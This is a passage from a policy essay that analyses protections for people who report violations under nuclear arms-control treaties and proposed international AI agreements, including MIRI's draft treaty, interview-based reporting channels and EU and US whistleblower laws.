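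The paragraphs on immunity cover people who report a *suspected* violation, but paragraph 11, on asylum, refers only to a violation. The treaty's summary extends asylum to people who report suspected violations, so the omission is probably a mistake. Still, a reluctant government could use it to refuse entry until inspectors had confirmed the report, which might take months. Paragraph 11 also omits families, whom Clark and Sohn had included.

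Article VII does not expressly require the home state to let a reporter leave. A reporter might rely on the guarantee of full civil and political rights, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights includes the right to leave any country. But the Covenant allows restrictions to protect national security, and an accused government would surely invoke that exception. Article VII also provides no escorts, emergency travel documents or shelter. Datan and colleagues call it "an open question" whether the model treaty does enough to encourage people to report a state's violations and to protect them from that state.

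### Payment, and leniency for those who confess first

Paragraph 12, also in brackets, would let the executive council pay people who provide important information. The drafters argue in their commentary that a state secretly seeking nuclear weapons could not be sure that its own people would not pass on what they knew "for a reward", but they could not agree to offer one. As drafted, payment would be a weak incentive because nobody could know in advance whether the council would pay or how much.

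Paragraph 13 deals with people who have broken the treaty themselves. Immunity under paragraph 8 covers reporting, so an engineer who had helped build a bomb could still face trial for building it. If she confesses before the Agency hears of the violation from anyone else, paragraph 13 allows the Agency to exempt her from punishment. The Agency must consider how serious the violation was and whether the damage has yet to occur or can be undone.

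The exemption is a clever addition because if two engineers on a secret project each suspect that the other may confess, both have a reason to go first. But it is discretionary, and the gravest violations, which the inspectorate would most want to hear about, are the least likely to qualify. A frightened engineer would want to know whether she would be exempt before she confessed. Weiss objects that the paragraph gives the Agency judicial or at least prosecutorial power, which he considers "rather unusual". He has a point, but without some such power the people who know most would have good reason to stay silent.

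### What the drafters could not agree on

In the ten paragraphs on reporting, the drafters bracketed the confidentiality rule, the words "in good faith", the time limit for appeals and the payment. They did not bracket the duty that overrides secrecy laws, the Agency's final say over national courts or the right of asylum. They all wanted abolition and disagreed mostly about how far to trust and reward reporters. Diplomats would probably have bracketed the second group of provisions instead, because it requires far more of governments.

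The text also changed very little. The ten paragraphs are the same in *Security and Survival* (Datan, Ware and colleagues, 1999), an edition published with comments from governments and others. Over the next eight years, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court came into force. In that period the drafters settled their doubts about sending suspects to the court and removed the brackets that marked those doubts, but they kept every bracket in the reporting paragraphs.

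### The 2017 ban treaty

In July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It contains none of the provisions on reporting in Article VII of the model treaty, so it neither requires people to report violations nor gives those who do immunity or a right of asylum.

The idea of citizen reporting had reached the negotiators. A UN working group that helped prepare the talks had suggested ways to verify such a treaty, which Mian and colleagues list as inspections, on-site sensors, satellite photography, radionuclide sampling, information sharing and citizen reporting. The model treaty's summary has a nearly identical list, but its next sentence promises protection and asylum to people who report violations, neither of which appears in the working group's list as Mian and colleagues give it.

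During the talks, Mian and colleagues argued that information from scientists and technicians inside nuclear programmes, and from ordinary citizens, would help any system of nuclear verification. They thought this especially important for exposing weapons research, which can leave little visible to satellites. The Princeton workshop report cites their work for the proposal to include a "Rotblat clause" in the treaty, with mechanisms for societal verification and protections for participants. Negotiators did not agree to the proposal.

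Who attended the conference may help explain this. About 130 states took part, and all but seven already had comprehensive inspection agreements with the IAEA in force. None of the participants had nuclear weapons, so they had little reason to expect reports from their own laboratories. The states whose engineers might have something to report did not attend.

The treaty also leaves most verification until later. Under Article 4, a nuclear-armed state that joins before disarming must submit a timed plan for eliminating its programme to an international authority that the members designate. Critics consider this weak. In *The TPNW and nuclear disarmament verification*, Philippe and Mian (2022) answer that the treaty does not follow the Cold War model, in which rivals assume that the other side will cheat. They want a disarming state to demonstrate that its politics, laws and institutions have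 changed. A law protecting people who report violations would fit that approach, because a government that still planned to cheat would have good reason not to pass one.

Since Rotblat wrote, societal verification has grown most in work that does not need insiders. Independent analysts, most of them in the United States and Western Europe, study commercial satellite images and other public data for signs of nuclear activity. The Princeton workshop report warns that they tend to look where the US government and its allies are already looking. Like government satellites, they are also limited when nuclear work moves indoors.

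The nuclear powers were still outside the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons when its first review conference ended in December 2026 (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). No nuclear-armed state has therefore had to negotiate an elimination plan under Article 4, and the treaty's members could still ask for a reporting clause when one does.

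## Asylum and protection in a draft treaty against superintelligence

The next detailed guarantee is in a draft agreement to stop any country from building superintelligence, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, announced on 18 November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts the work until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The earlier version's drafters admit that they are not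 well versed in international law, and some of the wording in both versions is loose.

Both versions limit training, the computation that produces an AI model, and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (together worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a monitored building. Both versions would also restrict research that makes AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train.

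Reports would go to a proposed inspectorate, called the International Superintelligence Agency in the website draft and the Coalition Technical Body in the paper. According to the website's notes, the Non-Proliferation Treaty could assign its inspections to the IAEA, which had existed since 1957, whereas an AI treaty would have to create its own agency.

In September 2026, AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that a candidate for UN Secretary-General wanted to regulate AI much like nuclear weapons. A week later, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed those calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but wanted practical solutions. On 29 September, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According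 to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

Protection for reporters is easy to leave out of such plans. A proposal for a coalition of middle powers, posted by eva b on the forum LessWrong, suggests using Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft to verify a ban, but the reporting clause is in Article X. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the clause, but MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. Scher and colleagues sketch a route that begins with voluntary declarations and shared information. Protection for reporters would begin with the full agreement at the fourth stage, so anyone who exposed a secret data centre before then would have to rely on existing law.

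### Why the drafters want reporters

Very large data centres are hard to hide. One with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and satellites can see its transmission lines. Smaller clusters are easier to hide, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 1,000 H100s could reach the legal limit on training in about 12 days. For clusters of that size, they rate satellites as only somewhat useful for checking another country and do not count on power monitoring at all. They give programmes for people who report violations their top rating at every cluster size from 100,000 chips down to 16. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning is sound, since an electrician who wired a hidden server room knows about it whatever its size.

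Forbidden research would be even harder to detect, because it might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Melman hoped that someone among tens of thousands of missile workers would talk, but that is of little help when only a few people may know about the work.

Scher and colleagues also want to fix a weakness in nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's system for checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In their reading, the safeguards encourage people to report problems, but neither the safeguards nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty would protect a reporter whose government retaliated. That person could rely only on the law of the country they had accused. Scher and colleagues expect some people on a secret project to fear superintelligence themselves, and want to reduce the dangers and losses they would face for speaking up. They also hope that governments will be less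 likely to cheat if they know someone might report them.

### Whom the clause covers

Paragraph 2 of Article X is almost the same in both versions. It protects people who, in good faith, provide credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. They may be employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers, public officials or anyone else with material information. It also protects family members and close associates who helped or are at risk because of the report.

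The violations listed include concealed chips, undeclared data centres, prohibited training or research, evasion of verification and falsified declarations. The clause also covers other activities that pose "a serious risk of human extinction", even if the treaty does not ban them, which could presumably include work on an engineered pathogen. A government could dispute such a report by arguing that the risk was not serious and that the reporter had only leaked a secret.

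The word "credible" may cause more trouble. The nuclear model's immunity covered reports of suspected violations, but the draft treaty requires information to be credible as well as offered in good faith, and the clause does not specify who judges credibility. A technician who sees a guarded room full of servers and wrongly concludes that it violates the treaty might learn only after reporting it that she had no protection.

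People who report violations can take their information to the coalition "or a Party", meaning any member government. This is a large change from the nuclear model, which gave immunity only for reports to its Agency or to the person's own National Authority. A Chinese engineer could qualify for protection by reporting to an American embassy, but going to a newspaper would still not count.

Neither version requires individuals to report violations. Scher and colleagues suggest that national leaders could promote reporting as a patriotic or humanitarian duty, which is closer to Szilard's position than to Clark and Sohn's.

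The draft treaty also offers no leniency to people who report a violation they took part in. Article IX requires each country to penalise forbidden research, and the drafters raise the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt at superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A prosecutor could therefore charge a reporter for the research and deny that the charge was related to her report. The nuclear model allowed its Agency to spare people who confessed first. The omission looks like an oversight, because the drafters are counting on people inside secret projects to come forward.

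### Retaliation, escape and money

Member states must prohibit and prevent retaliation, which includes dismissal, demotion, blacklisting, harassment, lawsuits, prosecution, visa cancellation, violence, imprisonment and "restriction of movement". The ban on restricting movement partly fills a gap in the nuclear model, which did not expressly require the home state to let a reporter leave. The protection extends to family and close associates, so a government could not lawfully punish a reporter by having her brother sacked.

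Article X would void non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements wherever they limited a protected report. This matters because AI companies protect many of their secrets by contract. Protection for people who reveal state secrets is less clear. The nuclear model's duty to report expressly overrode national security laws, whereas Article X cancels only contract terms. A reporter charged under a secrecy law would have to argue that the prosecution was retaliation.

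Mistreating someone who reports a violation is itself a violation of the treaty, as is revealing a protected identity without authority. The Executive Council, which governs the coalition, could respond by demanding more monitoring, making the state give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. In principle, a government that jailed an engineer for reporting a violation could lose some of its chips. But the listed penalties all fall on the state or its hardware, and none of them would free the engineer or restore her job.

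Member states would also offer reporters and their families "asylum or humanitarian protection". They would supply safe-conduct documents, which promise the holder safe passage, and coordinate secure transit. Making a covered report would be enough to qualify, as Melman had wanted, whereas the nuclear model required the reporter to be in danger and did not mention families.

The draft offers asylum or humanitarian protection, but humanitarian protection is often temporary, and the choice between them seems to rest with the receiving country. No particular country has to take a family, so each could wait for another to act. The clause also leaves unclear whether a colleague who helped with the report could come too, because it first counts close associates as covered reporters and later lists them separately. A safe-conduct document helps a reporter leave their own country only if the accused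 government honours it. Scher and colleagues cite the 1951 Refugee Convention and Cold War programmes for defectors as precedents.

The drafters seem undecided about paying people who report violations. They write that states could compensate genuine reporters, but that this might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Their notes on Article IX suggest offering financial incentives, but the clause itself promises "incentives" without providing any. An accused government would probably make the same complaint about asylum and arranged transit, which also help people defect. Szilard's scheme in *On Disarmament* was less open to this objection because the suspected government paid its own citizens.

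### How the two versions differ

The reporting clause hardly changed between the two drafts, but the institutions around it did.

| | Website draft | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority of the Council | Consensus of the Council |
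| Interviewing researchers | The agency | The United States and China, with the home state allowed to oversee |
| Details of declared training runs | The agency keeps them to itself unless it finds a violation | The technical body shares them with the United States and China |
| Amending the treaty | Any member state can block | Consensus of the Council |

The drafters deliberately moved away from a strong central agency. Scher and colleagues think no agreement will work without both the United States and China, and that each will insist on checking the other with its own intelligence services. They also want a small Council that can act quickly. These are reasonable views about power, but the changes make things harder for people in those two countries who report violations.

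The new amendment rule, for example, would let the United States and China together delete the reporting clause without asking any other member, perhaps after reports had embarrassed both. Under the website draft, a single country could block the deletion by objecting.

Interviews, like the regular questioning suggested in 1963, could also let researchers report discreetly. But the paper lets the home state oversee them to prevent misconduct, so a Chinese researcher might have to answer questions from Americans in front of a Chinese official.

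### Whether a Chinese or American reporter would be safe

Suppose an engineer in China learns that a military laboratory is running 1,000 undeclared chips and reports this to the Coalition Technical Body. Under paragraph 2 of the paper's Article X, the technical body may disclose her identity only when strictly necessary and with protective measures in place. Under paragraph 4, it must give the United States and China all the information it receives, including reports, and it "does not filter or withhold information", so China would receive her report.

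The text does not establish which of the two paragraphs prevails. A careful lawyer might reconcile them by arguing that paragraph 4 covers only information relevant to compliance, which the engineer's name arguably is not, or by treating the specific rule about reporters as an exception to the general rule about sharing. The drafters probably intended such an exception, and MIRI's summary repeats that the technical body must conceal the identity of anonymous sources. But an official who sent Beijing the whole file could still claim that paragraph 4 authorised it, and if that claim were accepted, the disclosure would not be a violation.

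Removing a whistleblower's name from her report might not protect her if few people know about the laboratory it describes. Reporting anonymously has the same weakness, because the government she is accusing still receives the report's contents.

A Chinese engineer would be safer reporting directly to the United States. The rule against withholding information binds only the technical body, so American officials could keep her name secret and remove revealing details before passing anything on. But reporting to a foreign government would also make her look like a spy. Article X would protect her on paper, but it would also encourage her to approach a foreign government, as critics of these schemes have feared. An American engineer would face the same choice with China, and might find it hard to persuade a jury that she talked to Chinese officials for the good of humanity.

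A smaller member country might suit both of them better. It could take in the reporter, check her story and pass on a summary that did not identify her. Article X allows this, since any member government can receive a report, but it provides no procedure.

Whistleblowers outside the United States and China would be better protected. If an engineer in France exposed a secret French project, her report would go to Washington and Beijing, and the French government would have no automatic right to see it and no veto over an inspection. The paper therefore offers the least protection in the two countries where its drafters say most frontier AI development takes place.

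### Whether the accused state could block action

China could block an inspection of the laboratory, because the Council can approve one only by consensus and an accused member does not have to abstain. Under the website draft, eight of the fifteen members could approve the inspection over China's objection. In both versions, the inspected state must also approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should reduce opportunities for delay.

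The drafters say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Convention has the opposite voting rule. Its inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within twelve hours to stop them, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes.

The veto also weakens the ban on retaliation. Under the draft treaty, the Council must determine that a violation has occurred before it can impose any penalty, so it could not punish China for imprisoning the engineer unless China agreed. The United States could protest, offer her family asylum or impose its own sanctions, but it can already do all of these without the treaty.

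China could not block everything. Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, and American intelligence agencies would know where to point their satellites. Article XII also allows any member with credible evidence of a serious violation to act alone. That member should normally start with measures such as sanctions, but as a last resort it could sabotage or bomb the laboratory. The Council reviews such an attack only after it has begun, and the United States could veto any finding that the attack was unjustified.

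This leaves a gap between doing nothing and using coercion, because the accused state can refuse an inspection, the mild step that would establish whether the engineer was right. If she only wanted someone to look inside the building, the chance that her report would instead lead to an air strike on her colleagues could be a good reason to keep quiet.

It would help if Paragraph 4 exempted reporters' names and any details likely to identify them, and if an accused Council member lost its vote on inspections and on retaliation. Neither change would be easy to negotiate. A government that cannot see the evidence against it will find it hard to answer, and may suspect its rival of inventing the report. The United States and China would also give up control over the accusations that worry them most, and the paper gave them that control to encourage them to join.

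## How an international AI agency could receive reports

Clark and Sohn's clause, the model nuclear convention and MIRI's draft all promise a great deal to people who report violations, but no government has adopted any of them. Some designers would ask states for much less. They want people to be able to tell an inspectorate what they know without their government finding out who spoke, and they would postpone or omit the other guarantees.

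Part of their case is that a government negotiating a treaty can accept a postal address or an interview room without agreeing that other countries may shelter its citizens from its courts. A modest channel inside the countries that matter will produce more reports than a sweeping guarantee in a treaty those countries refuse to sign.

They also argue that a good channel makes reporters safer because it prevents their government from identifying them, whereas immunity and asylum help only after it has done so. Reporters who are not identified keep their jobs, homes and access to secret information. An engineer who flees can describe the laboratory only as it was when she left, but if she stays unnoticed, she can report again next year.

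### Letters to a published address

Portnoy made an early version of this case in 1971. He thought a reporting system needed people willing to report, a secure way to reach the authority, violations that ordinary people would notice, and an authority able to tell true reports from false ones. He doubted that anyone could deliver rewards or asylum inside a hostile state, so he looked for a channel that needed neither.

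Portnoy thought the main requirement was that outsiders could test the channel constantly, and Melman's idea of mailing test letters to a published address met it. Portnoy would have treated missing or opened letters as evidence of a violation that could lead to sanctions.

Test letters work well against clumsy interference. If the police opened one in every hundred letters at random, and the authority could always tell when a letter had been opened, 200 test letters would have about an 87 per cent chance of exposing them. But competent police would intercept letters from people they already suspected, and the authority cannot send a test letter in the handwriting of an engineer under surveillance.

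Portnoy also made the channel one-way. Citizens could write to the authority, but each government could veto anything the authority wanted to publish to its citizens, to make sure that the scheme spread no ideology except arms control. This would reassure a government like the Soviet one, but the government could also veto the material Portnoy expected the authority to use to teach people what a violation looks like, such as advertisements in technical journals. The authority also could not write back to ask which building a letter referred to.

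His plan did little to help reporters once the police had found them. Both superpowers had laws that severely punished people for revealing national security information. Even if they repealed those laws, he wrote, people would fear informal reprisals and social ostracism. He answered that suppressing reporters would be evidence of a violation, and that the authority could make informal spot checks for such suppression.

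### An aid to a ban on multiple warheads

Portnoy wanted governments to use letters at first as an aid to conventional inspection, and to rely on them more only as governments gained experience of handling reports together. He did not expect letters alone to sustain a treaty.

His example was a ban on MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. American and Soviet negotiators were then meeting in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). MIRVs multiply a country's striking power without adding launchers, which could make a surprise attack on the other side's missiles look possible. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. An inspector would have to stand within a few feet of it, and the host could change the warheads beforehand unless inspectors could arrive anywhere unannounced. Neither country was likely to allow that. But the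 technicians who fitted the warheads would presumably know how many there were.

The United States' main assurance would have been a ban on testing, because the Soviet Union was still testing its MIRVs and could not rely on them without more tests, which the United States could observe from a distance. The United States had already begun to deploy MIRVs, so the Soviet Union's main assurance would have been that Congress debated military budgets openly and the press covered procurement. Letters from citizens would have added some confidence on both sides.

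The plan needed little administration. Staff borrowed from the UN Secretariat would sort the mail, and each government would plant test letters in the other's country. Each government would also compare any reports about its rival with its own intelligence and raise the serious ones at the talks. The 1972 SALT agreements left multiple warheads unrestricted, so nobody tried the plan.

The weak point for the reporter is who receives the letter. A Soviet technician who wrote to the authority would in effect be informing the American government, and Soviet law would have punished him for that.

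### Visits to a secured office

A laboratory that does secret AI work may watch its staff far more closely than a postal censor could. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting channel for staff who are watched this closely. The paper sets out six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Three use hardware, such as security features in the chips or sensors that measure power, and much of that hardware still needs research and testing. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

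People could send the agency encrypted messages, but encryption only protects a message as it travels between two computers. It does not help if a camera is filming the keyboard or the state has tampered with the computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose in-person meetings. The inspected company or government would have to send relevant employees at intervals to a building that the agency secures, perhaps a small office near their work.

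Every visit would last the same time, say twenty minutes, whether the visitor had nothing to report or was exposing a secret data centre. Someone watching the door could not tell who had made a report from who went in or how long they stayed. At the walk-in offices Szilard imagined, going in would have strongly suggested that the visitor was reporting a violation. The visits would also pass Portnoy's test, because the agency would notice at once if an engineer on the list failed to appear.

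An employer could cheat by leaving people off the list or sending impostors. To detect this, the agency could compare the names with scientific publications and social media, ask questions that someone in that job should be able to answer, and check whether the number of staff looks normal for the project. Anyone the employer did send could also reveal the deception during their own visit.

Interviewers' time would not be a great obstacle. If a laboratory had 1,000 relevant employees and each came for half an hour every three months, the visits would take 2,000 hours a year, roughly one interviewer's working time. Much larger suppliers, such as the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, have around 100,000 employees each and would each need about 100 interviewers on the same schedule. Baker and colleagues consider it impractical to send everyone from companies of that size and would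 limit visits mainly to the most relevant staff. People who are not under close surveillance could report through anonymous internet services such as Tor.

### Checking a declaration without giving away secrets

Many employees would not know that they had seen a violation. An engineer may know only that a cluster of chips ran at full power all spring. That matters if her employer declared the cluster idle, so she needs to see the declaration. The agency should not see all of the declaration, because it may contain trade secrets.

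Baker and colleagues suggest a fairly simple arrangement in which the employer loads information, such as training code or a record of which projects used which chips, onto a personal computer. The employee reads the parts that concern her work. A representative of the employer and one of the agency supervise her from places where neither can see the screen or keyboard. This keeps the agency from learning secrets from the screen and the employer from seeing which parts she focuses on. The agency takes away a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. It can then compare hashes to check that the employer showed the staff and the inspectors the same declaration.

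The employee could then talk to the agency in private, within limits that both sides had agreed. She could describe a suspected violation in general terms and give investigators what they would need to follow it up, but she could not hand over models, data or code. These limits matter a good deal for whether states would accept the scheme, since a government that would never let its engineers speak freely to foreigners might accept a short list of permitted subjects.

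The two sides could also agree on which questions the agency may ask. An employer could then ask its staff whether the agency was pressing them for trade secrets. This protects the employer but puts the reporter at some risk, because a manager who is allowed to ask an engineer what the agency asked can easily go on to ask what she answered.

### Which employees would know

Baker and colleagues list the people likely to know about each kind of violation. In the table, "specialists in evasion" are the engineers a state would need to defeat chip security or monitoring devices.

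| Violation | Employees who would have information |
|---|---|
| False declaration of a large AI project | Researchers and engineers on the declared project; officials and managers who ordered or coordinated the violation; specialists in evasion |
| Undeclared work on a known cluster | Researchers and engineers on the hidden work, or on permitted work altered to conceal it; officials and managers; specialists in evasion; staff who run or oversee the cluster |
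| Undeclared data centre | All the researchers, officials and specialists above; builders, maintenance workers and guards; suppliers of chips, power and equipment; staff who design and set up the cluster; finance, procurement and legal staff |

A hidden data centre involves the widest range of people, many of whom have no special loyalty to the project. Efforts to hide it can involve even more people. For example, a state that put its chips under water to hide them from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centres.

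False declarations are harder to uncover, because everyone who knows about them may work in one team. The agency could also look for specialists whose skills could be used for evasion. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and another put the number of serious ones in Europe at 200 or more. Those groups are small enough for an agency to give most of the leading researchers a chance to talk.

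### Where the design depends on the state

Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but say it is unclear how well they work. A state could divide the work so that each person sees only a fragment, and give the revealing parts to a few people it has vetted and monitors. The published papers on three well-known AI models list between 287 and 1,254 contributors, but a secret project might manage with fewer. Training, professional norms, rewards and asylum might encourage people to report, but Baker and colleagues do not know whether these would overcome a determined effort to keep staff loyal and uninformed.

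AI systems already write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a secret project needs fewer programmers who might report it. It would still need people to build and maintain data centres and give orders. Baker and colleagues also suggest training AI systems that do engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation.

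The design also needs the inspected state to keep sending its staff on the routine visits that hide the reporter. An agency could run a reporting programme without these visits, but reporters would lose that cover. A treaty could make refusing to send staff a violation in itself, and other states could treat a refusal as a sign of a more serious violation, though it would not show them where to look for one.

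National intelligence can work without the permission of the state being monitored, and Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. This supports Portnoy's view that reports should be one source among several. It also means the reporting channel works best in a country that has not yet decided to cheat, where it may still deter officials who are considering it.

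### How soon an agency could start

Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the shortest timetable for a whistleblower programme, estimating that designing and introducing one would take less than a year. Their survey of verification methods, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rates the feasibility of such programmes as high. Most of the technical methods it examines would need years of research. The programme they describe includes asylum guarantees and channels "robust to intense state surveillance".

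The "high" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. The rating therefore does not settle whether governments would agree to a programme or whether insiders would use it. It is also not a fully independent opinion on the design, because the only earlier work they list beside it is the then-unpublished paper by Baker and colleagues.

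I trust the timetable for setting up an office with interviewers more than the one for a working asylum system, which depends on other countries' immigration and security services.

### One report, from visit to referral

Suppose a treaty requires countries to declare every large cluster of AI chips. An electrical engineer whose firm supplies power equipment has helped to wire a building that the city's records list as a cold store. The building draws about 4 megawatts, which is far more than the refrigeration should need and enough for some 4,000 high-end chips at the rough rate Scher and Thiergart use.

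Her firm is part of the AI supply chain, so its technical staff visit the agency's office every three months. On her next visit, she checks the list of declared sites where her firm has worked and sees that the cold store is missing. She privately gives the agency its address, its power supply and the dates of the work, but brings no drawings. She leaves after her twenty minutes, even if she has more to say, because staying longer would draw attention to her. Anything she hasn't said must wait three months unless the agency makes everyone's visits longer.

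The agency now has a lead, which it compares with satellite images, chip sales and suppliers' records. It can also ask every visiting electrician about recent large installations, so that its questions don't identify her as the source. If the evidence remains ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that the agency first ask the government for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts. It could then investigate the site and its staff more closely, and after that seek more intrusive access than the treaty normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the government switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.

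The engineer is most at risk when the agency requests clarification. If it asks about only one cold store, the government will realize that somebody may have talked and will have time to move the chips. The agency could instead ask about several buildings at once, or wait until satellite images gave it another reason to ask.

If inspectors find the chips, the agency can refer the case to the treaty's members based on what the inspectors saw, without having to produce the engineer or disclose what she said. The best reason to treat a report as a lead rather than as testimony is that the agency can then keep it secret.

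She could still be in trouble. If thirty people knew what was in the building, the police can question all thirty. Because all thirty visited the agency, her own visit doesn't prove she reported anything, but that protects her only where the police need proof. Baker and colleagues mention asylum or refugee status as a possible incentive but do not explain how she would obtain it. An agency could open the office without settling this, but she would be taking a larger risk than the office's routine makes it appear.

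### Reporting channels in Europe

No international AI agency exists, but some governments have built parts of a reporting channel for their own laws. The European Union has gone furthest. At the end of November 2025, the European Commission opened a reporting tool at its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the people who can use it.

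According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them follow the progress of a report and answer questions without giving their names. The inbox allows replies, which Portnoy's one-way post did not, but it doesn't protect people whose computers are being watched.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive provides the legal protection. Koivula and Koch explain that it covers suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees and contractors. These people can report within their organisation, to national authorities or, in some urgent or dangerous situations, to the public. The directive has explicitly covered violations of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, about eight months after the tool opened.

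The AI Office is the nearest thing to an international recipient, because an engineer in France can report to a body that the French government does not control. However, it enforces EU law rather than a treaty. The AI Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it might not cover a secret government project.

People outside Europe can have a channel for reporting without being protected when they use it. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI insiders who raise concerns, advises Americans to consult a lawyer before they contact the EU's AI Office. Depending on the case, they may qualify for protection under the rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

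### Reporting laws in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, protects some employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California as still deciding how to implement the law a year later. The law's protection for safety warnings applies to catastrophic risks, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An undeclared data centre could break a treaty without creating a risk that anyone could show to be that large.

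The law also covers few people. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That leaves out the builders, suppliers and procurement staff who would be most likely to know about a hidden data centre.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a broader federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, had not left committee by June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) favours the federal approach because it would protect warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody had broken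 a law or reached California's threshold. The amendment would also cover contractors.

The bill lists only domestic recipients for reports. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 1792*, workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay if the company retaliated. An engineer who took the same warning to an international agency would have to look for protection elsewhere.

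Ganz and Koch (2026) advocate stronger laws in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, but the recipients to whom they recommend protecting reports are all American: attorneys general, state and federal agencies, law enforcement and members of Congress. They also identify two other gaps in protection that would affect people who report to an international agency. Many AI workers in the United States are foreign citizens who could lose their visas along with their jobs, so Ganz and Koch propose temporary permission to stay for those who report violations. Engineers also hold much of their pay in company shares, which existing laws do not clearly protect.

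California's law may not last in its present form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal in Congress to override state AI laws for three years, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws. A treaty agency that relied on one state's statute could lose its legal basis there even if the treaty stayed the same.

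### Connecting national channels to an agency

The simplest approach would be for each country to add the agency to its list of bodies to which people can report violations with legal protection. This could take a single clause in an employment law, although governments would also have to amend their secrecy laws before anyone could safely report on a military project. European and US laws would not protect an engineer in China from her own government, so China would need to pass a similar clause.

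Governments might more readily agree to let their own offices receive reports and forward them to the agency. Governments would keep control of their secrets, and the agency could use channels that people already know. But an office might hold back reports that embarrassed its own government, which are the ones the agency most needs.

A deadline for national offices to respond would help. Ganz and Koch note that the EU directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. A treaty could set the same limits and let people report to the agency when a national office missed them, provided that national law protected the second report as well as the first.

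## Why governments have resisted, and what they have accepted

Even a reporting channel as simple as a postal address or an interview room requires a government to let its people pass information abroad without permission. No nuclear-armed state has accepted that in an arms-control treaty. Governments have seldom had to explain their reluctance, because nobody has made a reporting clause a serious issue in talks between armed rivals. Much of the case against such clauses therefore comes from scholars and advisers who tried to predict what governments would say. It is a good case, and supporters of reporting have answered some parts of it much better than others.

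### Secrets, spies and defectors

The complaint that citizens would decide for themselves when to be disloyal is stronger than it may sound. A technician usually sees only one part of a programme, and she may not know that the treaty permits it or that her government has already explained it privately to the other side. If she reports a violation and is wrong, nobody can take the report back. A country that clears a million people for secret work would have to trust the judgement of even the most reckless of them.

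Portnoy answered that military secrets were worth less than they used to be. He argued that satellites already photographed the missile fields, missiles on submarines could survive a surprise attack, and deterrence required each side to know roughly what the other had. This argument holds for the number of missiles but is much weaker for submarine routes, codes or warhead designs, where one letter could do lasting damage. Baker and colleagues would address the problem more directly by limiting interviews so that an engineer could describe a suspected violation but not hand over data or code.

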